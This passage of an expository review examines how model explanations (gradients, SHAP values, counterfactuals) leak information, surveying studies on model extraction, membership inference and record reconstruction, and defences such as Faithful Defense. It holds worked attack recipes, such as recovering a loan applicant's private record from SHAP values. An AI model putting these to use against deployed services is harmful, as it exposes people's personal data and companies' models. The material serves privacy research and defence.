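Suppose each letter gives the two reasons that hurt the applicant most. Of the 60 applicants who missed a payment, 50 have it listed in their letters, because a low income and a short residence hurt the other ten more. It never appears for the 40 people with clean records. The thief guesses "yes" when he sees it and "no" otherwise, and is right 50 + 40 = 90 times. The marginal leakage is 30 percentage points. Comparing his 90% with the 50% of a coin toss would wrongly attribute 40 points to the reasons, because ten of those come from the refusals.

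Under the formula, an attack that uses an explanation does not prove that the explanation caused the harm. Suppose the thief also buys a list of local debtors and is right 95 times. If he would have been right 92 times with the list alone, the reasons added only three points, and a lender that stopped giving reasons would hurt its honest applicants while barely reducing the thief's accuracy.

Liu and colleagues, for example, tried to identify which images a classifier had learned from, and counted how many they could find while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand of the other images. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs, an older attack that used only the model's outputs found 0.5% of the training images. Adding explanations from seven methods gave between 0.3% and 0.6%, so the marginal leakage was about zero.

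They then designed a new attack that uses the explanation to choose which pixels to alter, alters more and more of them, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. With one common type of explanation, it found 5.0%, ten times as many as the old attack. But unlike the old attack, it also repeatedly queries the model with altered images. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a version that chose which regions to alter without using an explanation also did much better than older attacks. Part of the tenfold gain therefore comes from repeatedly querying the model with altered images.

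The tenfold figure seems to overstate what the explanations contributed, but the earlier result of zero also seems too reassuring, because it showed only that one attack didn't use them. Marginal leakage is always relative to a particular attack, and a better attack may be found later.

Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025), in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, train one attack on the original model and another on its surrogate, then subtract the success rate against the original from the success rate against the surrogate. They read a negative result as a sign that the surrogate reduces privacy risk, which is fair if attackers can reach only the surrogate. If the lender publishes a surrogate but keeps its web form open, attackers can still reach the original model. They can then attack whichever model is weaker, so the surrogate cannot make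 them worse off.

### What an explanation does for an attacker

In the studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, explanations were useful to attackers in six ways.

| Role | What the attacker gets from it | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient oracle | The model's slope at a chosen point | (2, −3, 0.5), which is the whole list of weights |
| Boundary location | A point where the decision changes | An income of €35,000, for someone with the applicant's other values |
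| Query guidance | Which features are worth varying next | Large attributions for income, so the rival varies income first |
| Training target for a copy | Something to imitate besides the decisions | A copy that has to match the lender's SHAP values too |
| Membership statistic | A number that tends to differ between training records and others | Nothing from the gradient, which is the same for everybody |
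| Encoding of the input | The private record in another form | An income attribution of −2, which the thief turns into €30,000 |

An attacker trying to learn whether a record was in the training data needs a more complicated target than the lender's model, such as a neural network. In a neural network, the numbers within an explanation often vary more when the input lies near the decision boundary. Records from outside the training data lie there more often, so high variation suggests that a record was not used in training.

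An attacker can use a single explanation, such as a set of SHAP values, to guide queries, train a copy of the model and infer the applicant's record. A small change to an explanation can also change what an attacker can do with it. The lender's gradient contains nothing about the applicant. But if the lender multiplies each number in it by the applicant's value for that feature, as some explanation methods do, the result is (6, −3, 1), and anyone who knows the weights can divide by them to recover her exact record, (3, 1, 2). Zhao and colleagues also found that they could reconstruct photographs better from gradients multiplied by the input than from gradients alone.

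So it helps to ask what an attacker could do with an explanation before asking what type it is. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by the type of explanation they target. This is useful to a developer who has already chosen SHAP and wants to know how it can be attacked, but less useful to the lender, because the thief and the rival might both use SHAP values for unrelated purposes.

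### How far the 25 studies reach

The finding that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe is based on results that vary a good deal within each type. Raw gradients make some models much easier to copy, but smoothed or averaged gradients helped the *MEGEX* attack less on harder images. Counterfactuals revealed membership for some combinations of data and method but almost nothing for others. The finding does not mean that every type is safe in some setting, and for a linear model like the lender's, a raw gradient always exposes the weights.

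Of the 25 studies, 13 concern copying models, nine membership, and four reconstructing private records or attributes, with one study counted twice. Oksuz and colleagues started from papers they had already assembled, followed the references of earlier surveys, and checked for newer work up to 2 August 2026. They did not use a fixed search protocol, so they may have missed some studies. They also included only attacks that use an explanation, so the collection cannot show how often explanations are useless to attackers.

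The coverage is uneven too. Counterfactuals appear in eight of the studies, and SHAP values and raw gradients appear in six each, while explanations of whole models are rare. Nearly all the data are tables or images. Researchers therefore know cases like the lender's three columns best, but there is little mature work on audio, sequential data or text, including the explanations that language models write.

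## Attackers who want to copy the model

A rival with a copy of the lender's model can use it to price his own loans, or test invented applicants on it until he finds some that would be approved. Model extraction means building such a copy from the original model's answers. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) distinguishes two motives. Someone who wants to run a competing service needs an accurate copy, one that is right about the people it scores. Someone preparing a further attack needs fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the copy agrees with the original, including its mistakes.

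### Copying the lender's formula

A rival can copy the lender's whole formula from one refusal if it contains both a gradient and a counterfactual. The gradient gives him everything except the pass mark. From our applicant's counterfactual, an income of €35,000, he can work out that the values (3.5, 1, 2) score 7 − 3 + 1 = 5, which is the pass mark.

If the lender returns only counterfactuals, he needs three refusals. He sends in testers with different records and notes the income that each would have needed:

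- one missed payment, two years at the address: €35,000
- no missed payments, two years at the address: €20,000
- no missed payments, four years at the address: €15,000

The first two lines show that a missed payment cancels out €15,000 of income. The last two show that two more years at the address are worth €5,000. The rival can now write his own rule, income − 1.5 × missed payments + 0.25 × years ≥ 2.5, which is the lender's formula divided by two and gives the same decision for everybody. (He can't invent a payment record, so at least one tester must really have missed a payment.)

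A lender that returns only "approved" or "declined" is not much safer. The rival can find each of those three incomes by repeatedly halving the range it could fall in, and ten applications narrow a range of €100,000 to about €100. He needs about 30 applications instead of three, but he can make 300. The counterfactuals do leak some extra information, but withholding them would not keep a formula this simple secret.

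*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) works out how many counterfactuals are enough to copy any linear model. The number depends on how the service measures which input is "nearest". If it uses straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough to copy the model, however many features it has. Suppose the lender used this measure. The nearest approved point to our applicant would then have her earn €1,509 more, miss 0.23 fewer payments and stay at her address two weeks longer. These changes (0.151, −0.226, 0.038) are useless as advice, but they are in the same proportions as the model's weights, because the shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle.

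If the service instead adds up the changes, or looks only at the largest one, the shortest route no longer reveals the weights. Otto and colleagues prove that an attacker can then copy the model with one more counterfactual than there are features, which is four for the lender. (Their method uses one request to find out which way the counterfactuals move, and the rival above could skip it.) They also consider robust counterfactuals, which leave a safety margin so that a small change in circumstances does not undo the result. With these, the attacker needs about twice as many requests, because they also have to ask for the plain decision each time. Both choices help the lender, but going from one request to eight would hardly delay a determined rival.

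The proofs assume that the service finds the exact nearest counterfactual and that any feature can take any value, even a fraction of a missed payment. Real services often use approximate searches and rule out changes that nobody could make, so the exact counts do not apply to them. The three refusals above suggest that a whole-number feature is only a small obstacle if another feature can vary freely.

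Otto and colleagues also cover an attacker who cannot choose his questions and has seen only a few decisions. Suppose he knows that the lender approved someone with €20,000 and no missed payments but refused someone with €30,000 and one missed payment, and that both had been at their address for two years. If the model is linear, he can predict, without knowing any of its weights, that it will also refuse someone with €40,000, two missed payments and two years at their address. Adding €10,000 and one missed payment lowered the score the first time, so it will lower it again.

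### Neural networks and gradients

A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, and Milli and colleagues found a way to use this variation to copy the network. They considered networks with one hidden layer, where each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. While the same units stay switched on, the network behaves like a linear formula and its gradient is constant. When an input crosses the point at which one unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps by that unit's weights multiplied by the weight the network gives the unit.

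The lender could create such a jump by deciding that income above €60,000 counts half as much. The gradient would be (2, −3, 0.5) for someone on €50,000 and (1, −3, 0.5) for someone on €70,000. The difference, (−1, 0, 0), shows that the new unit responds only to income and takes off one point for every €10,000 above the threshold. An attacker can then find the €60,000 threshold by repeatedly halving the range between the two incomes.

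The attack on a full network works the same way. The attacker draws a random line through the space of possible inputs and uses binary search to find two nearby points on it with different gradients. The difference between the gradients gives him one unit's weights, but not their sign. He repeats this for each of the h hidden units, then solves a set of linear equations for the signs. He needs on the order of h log h gradient queries, however many inputs the network has. With scores alone, he would need on the order of h times the number of inputs, because each reply contains a single number. The proof requires that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights, so it does not cover networks with more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues left deeper networks as an open question.

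An attacker can train a copy to match the original model's gradients as well as its outputs. In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a copy of a small image network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. Accuracy here means how often the copy read the digit correctly, not how often it agreed with the original. An attacker who had no pictures of digits and sent random noise instead reached 84% with 10 gradient queries, but only 71% with 10,000 prediction queries.

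Gradients helped less against larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they cut the number of queries a hundredfold for the small network but only tenfold for two much larger ones, VGG11 and ResNet-18. When the attacker guessed the design wrongly and used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients helped very little.

Copying a model can also take millions of requests. Oksuz and colleagues report that their *MEGEX* attack brought its copy of an image classifier to 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million requests. An earlier attack without explanations needed 20 million to reach the same accuracy, and *MEGEX* reached 92% with that many. Explanations therefore cut the number of requests needed for 81% accuracy by a factor of eight, but at one request per second, 2.5 million would still take four weeks. A company that returns raw gradients from a small model on a few columns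 of data has much more reason to worry than one with a large image classifier.

### Learning from counterfactuals

Few lenders would give the public a gradient, but it is natural to give an applicant a counterfactual. Aïvodji and colleagues were the first to study how an attacker can use counterfactuals to copy a model. Their attacker submits a batch of real or made-up profiles, collects the decision and the counterfactual for each, and trains his own network on both. Each request gives him an approved and a refused case that are fairly close together, so he learns more about the decision boundary than he would from two random profiles.

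They tested the attack on three public datasets. In Adult, which comes from the US census, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The results depended on what the attacker knew about the people in the training data:

| What the attacker knows | Fidelity after 100 requests | Fidelity after 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Has similar people to send in | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how common each value of each feature is | 86% | 93–94% |
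| Knows neither | 82% | 84–86% |

Knowing the target network's design made almost no difference to attackers trying to copy it. Keeping the architecture secret therefore gives a company little protection, since an attacker can try several designs and keep the best.

Aïvodji and colleagues compared their attack with a conventional one that used 8,059 predictions and no counterfactuals. The conventional copy's fidelity was only 81%, lower than the counterfactual attack achieved with 100 requests and no knowledge of the data. However, the conventional copy was right about people's incomes 76% of the time, and about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so it had probably learned little more than to give everyone the most common answer. If so, always giving that answer would yield a fidelity of roughly 81%, and the 84–86% in the last row is a modest achievement. The 93–94% in the middle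 row is still impressive, because a rival can often look up how common each income or age is.

The copies improved further when each request returned three, five or seven counterfactuals. This result conflicts with the advice to give applicants several diverse options. The attacker can also send all the requests at once, without waiting for answers, so they look much like ordinary traffic, particularly if they are spread over several accounts.

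*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) adds a second step, asking for a counterfactual of the counterfactual. Suppose the lender's search is imprecise and tells our applicant to earn €40,000 when €35,000 would be enough. The rival then sends in someone who earns €40,000 and asks what income would have led to a refusal. If the answer is €34,000, the rival knows that the limit lies between €34,000 and €40,000. A lender that explains only its refusals would block the second step, because the second person gets the loan.

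Oksuz and colleagues list *DualCF* as more efficient than one-sided extraction, but a later comparison found no advantage. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) compared the two attacks, using 3,000 requests, on models trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in Florida. Copies made with *DualCF* agreed with the original on 98–100% of cases, and copies made with one-sided extraction agreed on practically all of them.

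### Exact copies of trees and forests

Khouna and colleagues' own attack recovers a decision tree exactly. The attacker starts with the whole range of possible inputs, submits the point at its centre, and requests the nearest counterfactual within that range. The feature that changes, and the value at which it changes, identify one of the tree's splits. The attacker divides the range at that split and repeats the procedure in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision, so the attacker doesn't need to search it further.

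The surrogate that the lender published earlier is a tree, so it can serve as an example. Suppose the rival wants to copy its decisions for applicants with no missed payments and incomes from zero to €100,000. He first asks about an income of €50,000, and learns that the tree approves it and that the nearest refusal is just under €25,000. He then asks about €62,500, the middle of the range above €25,000, and learns that there are no refusals in that range. Finally he asks about €12,500, the middle of the range below €25,000, and learns that there are no approvals there. After three requests he knows the decision for every such applicant with certainty, which a copy trained on examples never gives him.

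The attack also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Khouna and colleagues copied forests of 5 to 100 trees trained on COMPAS with between 74 and 148 requests on average, although the forests contained from about 490 to 9,150 nodes. Large forests are quite redundant, so a much smaller tree can often make all the same decisions.

COMPAS is an easy case, however, because it has only five features, three of which are yes-or-no. In the worst case, the number of requests grows with the product of the number of splits on each feature, and a model with ten features and nine splits on each could have ten billion parts to check. The attack also needs a service that finds the exact nearest counterfactual within any range the attacker specifies. The lender's form does not offer this, but a tool that let applicants say which details they could change, and by how much, would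 come close.

Approximate counterfactuals can be more dangerous to reveal than exact ones. When Khouna and colleagues tested attacks that train a copy on examples, approximate counterfactuals usually produced better copies, probably because they were more varied. Exact counterfactuals helped only an attack designed to exploit the guarantee that no nearer counterfactual exists.

### Attributions as a guide to the next question

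The SHAP values of a linear model reveal its weights almost as directly as a gradient does. The rival can compare two explanations, as the letter thief did for income, and if his two testers differ on all three features, he learns every weight.

For other models, an attribution mainly helps the attacker choose which inputs to query. AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by the same three researchers who wrote *SoK*, uses LIME or SHAP to find the features that matter most near a given input. It changes those features first, looks for points where the decision flips, and trains a copy on the results. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it needed 100 requests to produce a close copy of a logistic regression model for breast cancer data. They could not say how many requests this saved, because there was no published figure on that dataset for the older attack they wanted to compare it with.

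AUTOLYCUS failed on images. LIME and SHAP spread the attribution for a photograph over hundreds or thousands of pixels, and these pixel-level values did not contain enough information to guide the attack. Complicated decision trees were also hard to copy, because the attacker needed more varied data of his own to reach all their branches.

Despite that failure, attackers can use image explanations in other ways. In an attack called DTMEA, the attacker trains the copy to reproduce the model's explanations as well as its predictions. (Attackers can use a similar idea to copy a language model from its written reasoning.) Oksuz and colleagues consider DTMEA one of the cleaner tests of what explanations add, because it compares the same attack design with and without them. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points on two easy sets of images, and by up to 9.25 points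 on CIFAR-10.

### Adding noise

Blurring an explanation a little before releasing it barely slows copying. Milli and colleagues tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered versions of the input, and their attack worked practically as well as with raw gradients. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which the defender distorted the explanations that an attacker was using to copy image classifiers. The attack's accuracy changed by 0.49 percentage points on one dataset and 0.65 on another.

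A small distortion can change how an explanation looks while leaving most of its information intact. If the lender added fresh random noise to the gradient in every reply, the rival could also average several replies to reduce the noise.

Stronger distortion of counterfactuals can make a model harder to copy. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) built differential privacy into the program that generates them. Oksuz and colleagues report that the copies' agreement with the original model then fell towards the level of copies made without counterfactuals, and that the counterfactuals kept some of their value as advice. Differential privacy is designed to protect records rather than hide a model, so the benefit probably comes from the distortion itself.

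That distortion harms honest applicants. If noise changed our applicant's €35,000 figure to €33,000, she might get a raise, apply again and be refused again. If it changed the figure to €42,000, she might wait a year longer than necessary to reapply.

### Faithful Defense: true reasons that reveal less

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) propose Faithful Defense, a method that adds no noise and never gives a false reason. It applies to models made of rules, where each rule is a list of conditions. The model refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Decision trees fit this description. Scoring formulas also fit once the designer has divided each feature into bands, so the lender could convert its scoring formula.

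Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it includes every condition of some rule that the person meets. It may also include other conditions that are true of her. In their example, a lender refuses anyone with an income under $5,000. It may tell a 20-year-old that it refuses people with an income under $5,000 who are no older than 20. This is true, but a rival who reads it learns nothing about people over 20. The lender could have obtained the same explanation honestly by splitting its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for everybody else.

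The more conditions an explanation contains, the fewer people it describes. But a letter with thirty conditions would be unreadable, so the method limits how many can be added and looks for the ones that narrow the group most. For example, the lender's rule from earlier refuses anyone with an income below €35,000, at least one missed payment and no more than two years at their address. Suppose 40 past applicants meet this rule and the lender may add two conditions.

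| Condition that is true of our applicant | How many of the 40 it excludes | How many of the remaining 18 it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Income of at least €25,000 | 22 | (already chosen) |
| No more than one missed payment | 18 | 5 |
| At least one year at the address | 12 | 9 |

The greedy version of the method first picks the income condition, because it excludes the most people. It then counts again among the 18 who are left. The condition on missed payments initially excluded more people than the one on the address, but the income condition has already excluded most of them, so the method picks the address second. The final explanation is an income from €25,000 up to €35,000, at least one missed payment, and between one and two years at the address. It describes nine past applicants instead of 40.

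This is the maximum coverage problem, which involves choosing a fixed number of overlapping sets that together cover as many items as possible. Here each set contains the people whom one condition excludes. Finding the best choice can be very slow for large problems, but the greedy method always covers at least 63% as many people as the best choice would. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, the greedy method usually took less than a tenth of a second per explanation, while an exact solver usually took seconds.

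The method also reuses explanations. If an explanation the lender has already sent fits a new applicant, the lender sends it to her too. A rival who submits slight variations on our applicant's details therefore receives the same text each time, until a variation falls outside the group the text describes.

### How well it protected three credit models

Zhong and colleagues tested Faithful Defense on models trained on three credit datasets: 10,459 records from the credit-scoring company FICO, 1,000 from a German dataset and 480 loan applications. The attacker could make 2,000 requests and knew how common each value was. He chose his requests in one of three ways:

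- at random, outside the groups that earlier explanations described
- with an active learning algorithm, which picks the cases that should teach him most
- by taking a feature that explanations often mentioned and moving it just past the stated limit

He then trained a copy and added the explanations to it as ready-made rules.

Faithful Defense's explanations described a smaller share of refused people than either the original rules or those rules with randomly chosen conditions added, on all three datasets and with all three kinds of request. This usually made the attacker's copies worse on the FICO and German data, even after 2,000 requests. Sometimes the copies were about as bad as those made with no explanations, so the marginal leakage was close to zero.

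The benefit was much less clear on the loan applications. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works better on larger datasets, which is plausible but hard to establish from three datasets. They also concede that no explanation method can stop an attacker who can make enough requests, because the attacker can copy a model from its decisions.

Zhong and colleagues converted LIME's output into conditions of the same form as Faithful Defense's and measured what share of the people the model did not refuse met those conditions. The share was 19.8% in the FICO data, 15.7% in the German data and 3.3% in the loan data. For Faithful Defense it was zero, as its definition guarantees. Surprisingly, when the attacker moved features past their stated limits, LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better than Faithful Defense after the first 1,000 requests. An attacker can trust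 a faithful explanation and build it into the copy, whereas LIME's errors mislead attackers along with everyone else.

### Whether a narrowed reason still helps the applicant

Zhong and colleagues suggest that applicants could use these explanations to check their data, appeal decisions and improve their situation, among other things. They did not test any of these uses with people, but the lender's example gives some idea of how applicants might use the explanations.

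The narrowed letter helps our applicant find mistakes. It shows her that the lender counted a missed payment, so she can object if the payment belongs to somebody else. It also gives her income and years at the address more precisely than the plain reasons did, so she has more to check. But she may spend weeks correcting a detail that the lender added only to narrow the group.

It is much worse as advice. Everyone in the group the letter describes will be refused, but people outside it may also be refused. Our applicant might conclude that she only has to stay at her address for more than two years. After three years she would score 4.5, and the lender would refuse her again under a different rule. She needs four years, which the letter does not mention.

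Added conditions can also mislead. The 20-year-old in Zhong and colleagues' example could reasonably wait for his birthday, although his age did not affect the lender's decision. He might also accuse the lender of age discrimination, and an auditor who saw only the letters might agree. Zhong and colleagues recommend a notice that other reasons may exist, but this would not correct either mistake. The lender could reduce the problem by never adding conditions about sensitive features such as age, or about anything an applicant is likely to try to change, but it would then have fewer conditions to choose from.

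Zhong and colleagues say their method is not meant to tell people how to get a different result. Telling someone that changing one feature would reverse the decision reveals that the model uses that feature, which the method is designed to hide. The lender therefore cannot fix the letter by adding what would have been enough. If it told the applicant that €35,000 would do, the rival would get the same information in his own refusals, and he would need only three of them to copy the model.

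## Attackers who want personal data

The lender trained its model on the records of past customers and uses it to score new applicants. The model's explanations can reveal personal data about both groups, but a measure that protects past customers may give applicants no protection.

An attacker interested in past customers usually tries membership inference. Learning that someone's record was in the training data can harm that person even if the attacker learns nothing else. If the lender had trained a model only on people who fell behind on a loan, the attacker would learn that anyone he found in the training data had fallen behind. An attacker interested in the applicant already knows she applied, because he has her explanation. He aims for record reconstruction, which means recovering the private input the explanation describes.

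### Why training records can get unusual explanations

A model overfits when it learns details of its training records that don't hold for other people. Such a model usually makes predictions with very high confidence for its training records and lower confidence for new ones, which more often lie close to its decision boundary. Many explanations reveal how close a record is to that boundary.

Suppose the lender used an S-shaped (logistic) curve to turn its score into a probability of approval, with a score of 5 giving 50%. The curve is steep near 5 and flattens further away. For an applicant with a score of 5, the gradient of the probability would be (0.5, −0.75, 0.125). For one with a score of 8, it would be (0.09, −0.14, 0.02), less than a fifth as large. If training records tended to lie further from the boundary than other records, a small gradient would suggest that a record was in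 the training data.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) presented the first attack based on this idea. The attack measures how much the numbers in an explanation vary, and guesses that a record was in the training data if the variation is below a threshold. Attackers can set the threshold by training a similar model on their own data, since they know which records they used. The attack worked on gradients and, less well, on several related methods. SmoothGrad resisted it better. Shokri and colleagues attributed this to the altered inputs SmoothGrad averages over, which don't resemble real data and can make the explanation less accurate.

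The link between variation and membership depends on the number of features. In tests on artificial data with few features, there was no link, because the records were densely packed and left the boundary little room to vary. The link appeared as the number of features grew, then weakened again once there were so many that the model failed to learn. The lender's formula has only three weights and can't fit itself to any single customer, so its explanations should reveal practically nothing about who was in the training data, apart from the averages behind its SHAP values. A lender with a neural network and 200 features couldn't assume that.

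Counterfactuals give the distance to the boundary more directly. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) guessed that a record was in the training data if its counterfactual was unusually far away. On HELOC, a set of credit records from FICO, the attack reached an AUC of 0.679. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random record from the training data above a random record from outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5. On their other datasets, the attack did little better than chance.

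### Why false alarms matter more than averages

Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 past customers and 1,000 other people. A broad attack flags 600 of the customers and 400 of the others, so it classifies 60% of the list correctly. A cautious attack flags 50 customers and one other person. It classifies only 52% of the list correctly, but almost everyone it flags is a customer.

The difference grows when customers are rare. In a town with 1,000 customers and 99,000 other adults, the broad attack would flag 600 customers and 39,600 other people, so only 1.5% of the people it flagged would be customers. The cautious attack would flag 50 customers and 99 other people, so a third would be customers. Researchers therefore increasingly report the share of training records an attack finds when it wrongly flags only a small fraction of other records, such as one in a thousand. Random guessing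 would find 0.1% of training records at that rate.

Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, give a clear example of averages misleading. They attacked image classifiers through LIME explanations. On CIFAR-100, the attack's average accuracy was 87%, but it found only 0.7% of the training images at one false alarm in a thousand. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, its accuracy was lower, at 80%, but it found 37%. (They had only about 600 traffic signs to test on, so the 37% is a rough figure.)

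The HELOC attack found 5.13% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. Guessing with the same false alarm rate would find about a fifth as many training records. In the imaginary town, the attack would flag 51 customers and 990 other people, so a flag would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

### How much explanations add

Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, ran a membership attack with and without counterfactuals. On a model that used brain-wave recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Of the records the attack identified as training data, the share that actually were rose only from 70% to 71%. The attacker therefore found more of the training records, but with little more certainty about each one. The paper reports no results at a low false-alarm rate.

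The strongest results come from attacks on images, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, which hides important pixels and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect this attack relies on. When they hid the 10% of pixels with the largest gradients, the model's predictions moved by 2.6 on their scale for training images and 2.2 for others. The gap was clearest when they hid 20% of the pixels and had nearly closed at 50%, when too little was left of any image.

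*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three sets of images. The attacker trains a model, computes explanations for images that were and weren't in its training data, and trains a second model to tell the two sets of explanations apart. The attack uses no predictions or confidence scores. On CIFAR-10, at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the share of training images it identified ranged from 0.95% with Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, to 45% with Anchors, which looks for parts of an input that are enough to fix the prediction. On traffic signs, the figure for Anchors was 81%.

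These numbers describe a worst case. When the attacker trained and tested their own model on images from the same source, which is the usual procedure, the attack found between 0.07% and 0.52% on CIFAR-10 with the seven explanation methods Ben Hmida and colleagues tried. It became much stronger only when the images left out of training came from a different source, so it may have learned partly to recognise a different kind of picture. The attacker also had some of the real training images, and the researchers kept the best of 20 runs. Without any real training images, the attack fell from 10.4% to 5.7% on SmoothGrad and from 10.3% to 4.6% on LIME, though most of the others changed little.

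Anyone who receives an explanation normally receives the prediction too, so an attack that uses explanations alone can't show how much they leak beyond what the prediction reveals. On CIFAR-100 with SmoothGrad explanations, the attack by Liu and colleagues, which uses both explanations and predictions, found about 16% of training images, while the *DeepLeak* attack found 7%.

### Explanations that contain someone else's record

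Some explanations consist of training records, so an attacker who sees them has nothing to infer. Shokri and colleagues studied a method that explains a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. When the model made a prediction for a training record, the explanation often included that same record. The researchers then tried to collect the whole training set. Random requests soon stopped revealing new records, because a few odd ones, especially those that were mislabelled, influenced decisions for almost any input. So they wrote an algorithm that looks for inputs on which the records already found have little influence. When the data had many features, the algorithm recovered almost the entire dataset. People from minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence.

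A counterfactual can do the same harm if it is a real person's record. Suppose the lender finds our applicant's counterfactual by looking up the most similar past customer it approved, rather than computing it from its formula, and tells her, "A customer with an income of €36,000, one missed payment and two years at the address got the loan." If she knows that the man downstairs borrowed from this lender and moved in two years ago, she may learn his income and that he missed a payment. This is a linkage attack, because she links an anonymous record to a person through details she already knew.

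With three features, many customers might fit. If the record also included an occupation, a postcode and a number of children, only one customer might fit. Removing names doesn't help much, since she can identify the customer without one. The lender can avoid the problem by computing the counterfactual from its formula. The resulting €35,000 is a point on the approval line, and no customer needs to have earned that amount.

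### Recovering the applicant's record

The letter thief from earlier estimated our applicant's income by comparing her SHAP values with his own. If he knows the lender's weights and averages, he can recover her whole record. In a linear model like the lender's, each attribution is the weight times the difference between her value and the average, so he can turn the formula round:

value = average + attribution ÷ weight

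Her attributions were −2, −1.5 and −1, which gives:

- income: 4 + (−2 ÷ 2) = 3, or €30,000
- missed payments: 0.5 + (−1.5 ÷ −3) = 1
- years at address: 4 + (−1 ÷ 0.5) = 2

Toma and Kikuchi studied this linear case, in which the recovery is exact. The thief can learn the weights and averages from his own test applications, for every feature he can vary. He could also get the weights from a rival who has already copied the model, so a lender that keeps its formula secret protects its applicants as well as its business.

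Rounding the attributions gives limited protection. If the lender rounded them to whole points, the thief would still know that her income was between €27,500 and €32,500. He would also still know her exact number of missed payments, because each missed payment changes the attribution by three points.

More complicated models don't allow such a simple calculation, but Luo and colleagues recovered private inputs from them too, using the SHAP services of Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and IBM's AIX360 toolkit. Their first attacker has records similar to the victim's, requests explanations for them, and trains a model to infer records from explanations. The second has no such data but could still recover most of the features, because a feature's attribution often rises or falls roughly in line with its value over small ranges.

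Attackers can also use heat maps to reconstruct images. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to rebuild the original image from the explanation and the prediction. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that, in Zhao's study, explanations based on a network's internal activations exposed more of the image than gradients did. Grad-CAM uses such activations, yet it revealed the least about training-set membership on CIFAR-10. A hospital that chose Grad-CAM to protect the patients in its training data could therefore expose more of the scan being explained.

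Counterfactuals reveal less about the applicant, though more than they seem to. Someone who knows the formula and reads that €35,000 would have been enough can work out that 3 × missed payments − 0.5 × years must equal 2. The applicant could have missed one payment and lived there for two years, or missed two and lived there for eight, but she must have missed at least one.

| Explanation | What it reveals about past customers | What it reveals about the applicant to someone who knows the formula |
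|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Practically nothing | Nothing |
| SHAP values | Their averages | Her whole record |
| Counterfactual from the formula | Practically nothing | An income under €35,000 and at least one missed payment |
| Counterfactual from a customer file | One customer's record | An income that was too low |
| Plain reasons | Practically nothing | A low income and a missed payment |

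### Race and sex when the model never saw them

Duddu and Boutet tried to infer people's race and sex from models' explanations, including explanations from models that had neither attribute as an input. They scored the attack with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive guesses that are right with the share of true cases found. Across four datasets and four explanation methods, the attack averaged about 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex. They concluded that leaving race and sex out of a model's inputs does not protect that information.

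That conclusion is fair, but the explanations added little to the leakage. Duddu and Boutet also list results for an earlier attack that used only the model's predictions on the same four datasets. That attack's scores average 0.83 for race and 0.79 for sex, so the marginal leakage from the explanations is about zero. Some of the scores are also less impressive than they look. In the credit card data, about 60% of people are of one sex, so guessing that sex every time would give an F1 of 0.75, which is higher than the 0.72 to 0.74 scored by the attack on explanations.

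The explanations did help the attacker when race and sex were among the inputs. For race in the COMPAS data, the attack scored 0.69 with predictions alone and between 0.95 and 1 with explanations. This is expected because an input's attribution depends on its value. If the lender's formula included sex, coded as 0 or 1, with a weight of 1 and an average of 0.6, the attribution for sex would be −0.6 for one sex and +0.4 for the other, so it would reveal the applicant's sex. A lender that removes sex from its model also removes this attribution, but the other features may still hint at the applicant's sex, whether or not the lender explains its decisions.

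### What private training covers

Differential privacy is the standard way to limit what a model reveals about its training data. Let M be a program that involves some randomness, such as a training procedure that adds noise. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

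A small ε means adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the chance of any result. The term δ is an allowance for exceptions, typically one in 100,000 or less.

The definition limits every membership attack. If S is the set of all outputs that would lead an attacker to say "her record was in the data", then his rate of correct accusations is at most e^ε times his rate of false ones, plus δ. With an ε of 1 and a false accusation rate of one in a thousand, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of the training records. With an ε of 8, the limit would be about 300%, which doesn't constrain any attack. Ben Hmida and colleagues used values from 8 to 10 in their comparisons and Sharma and colleagues used 100, so any protection they saw came from noise disrupting particular attacks, not from the guarantee.

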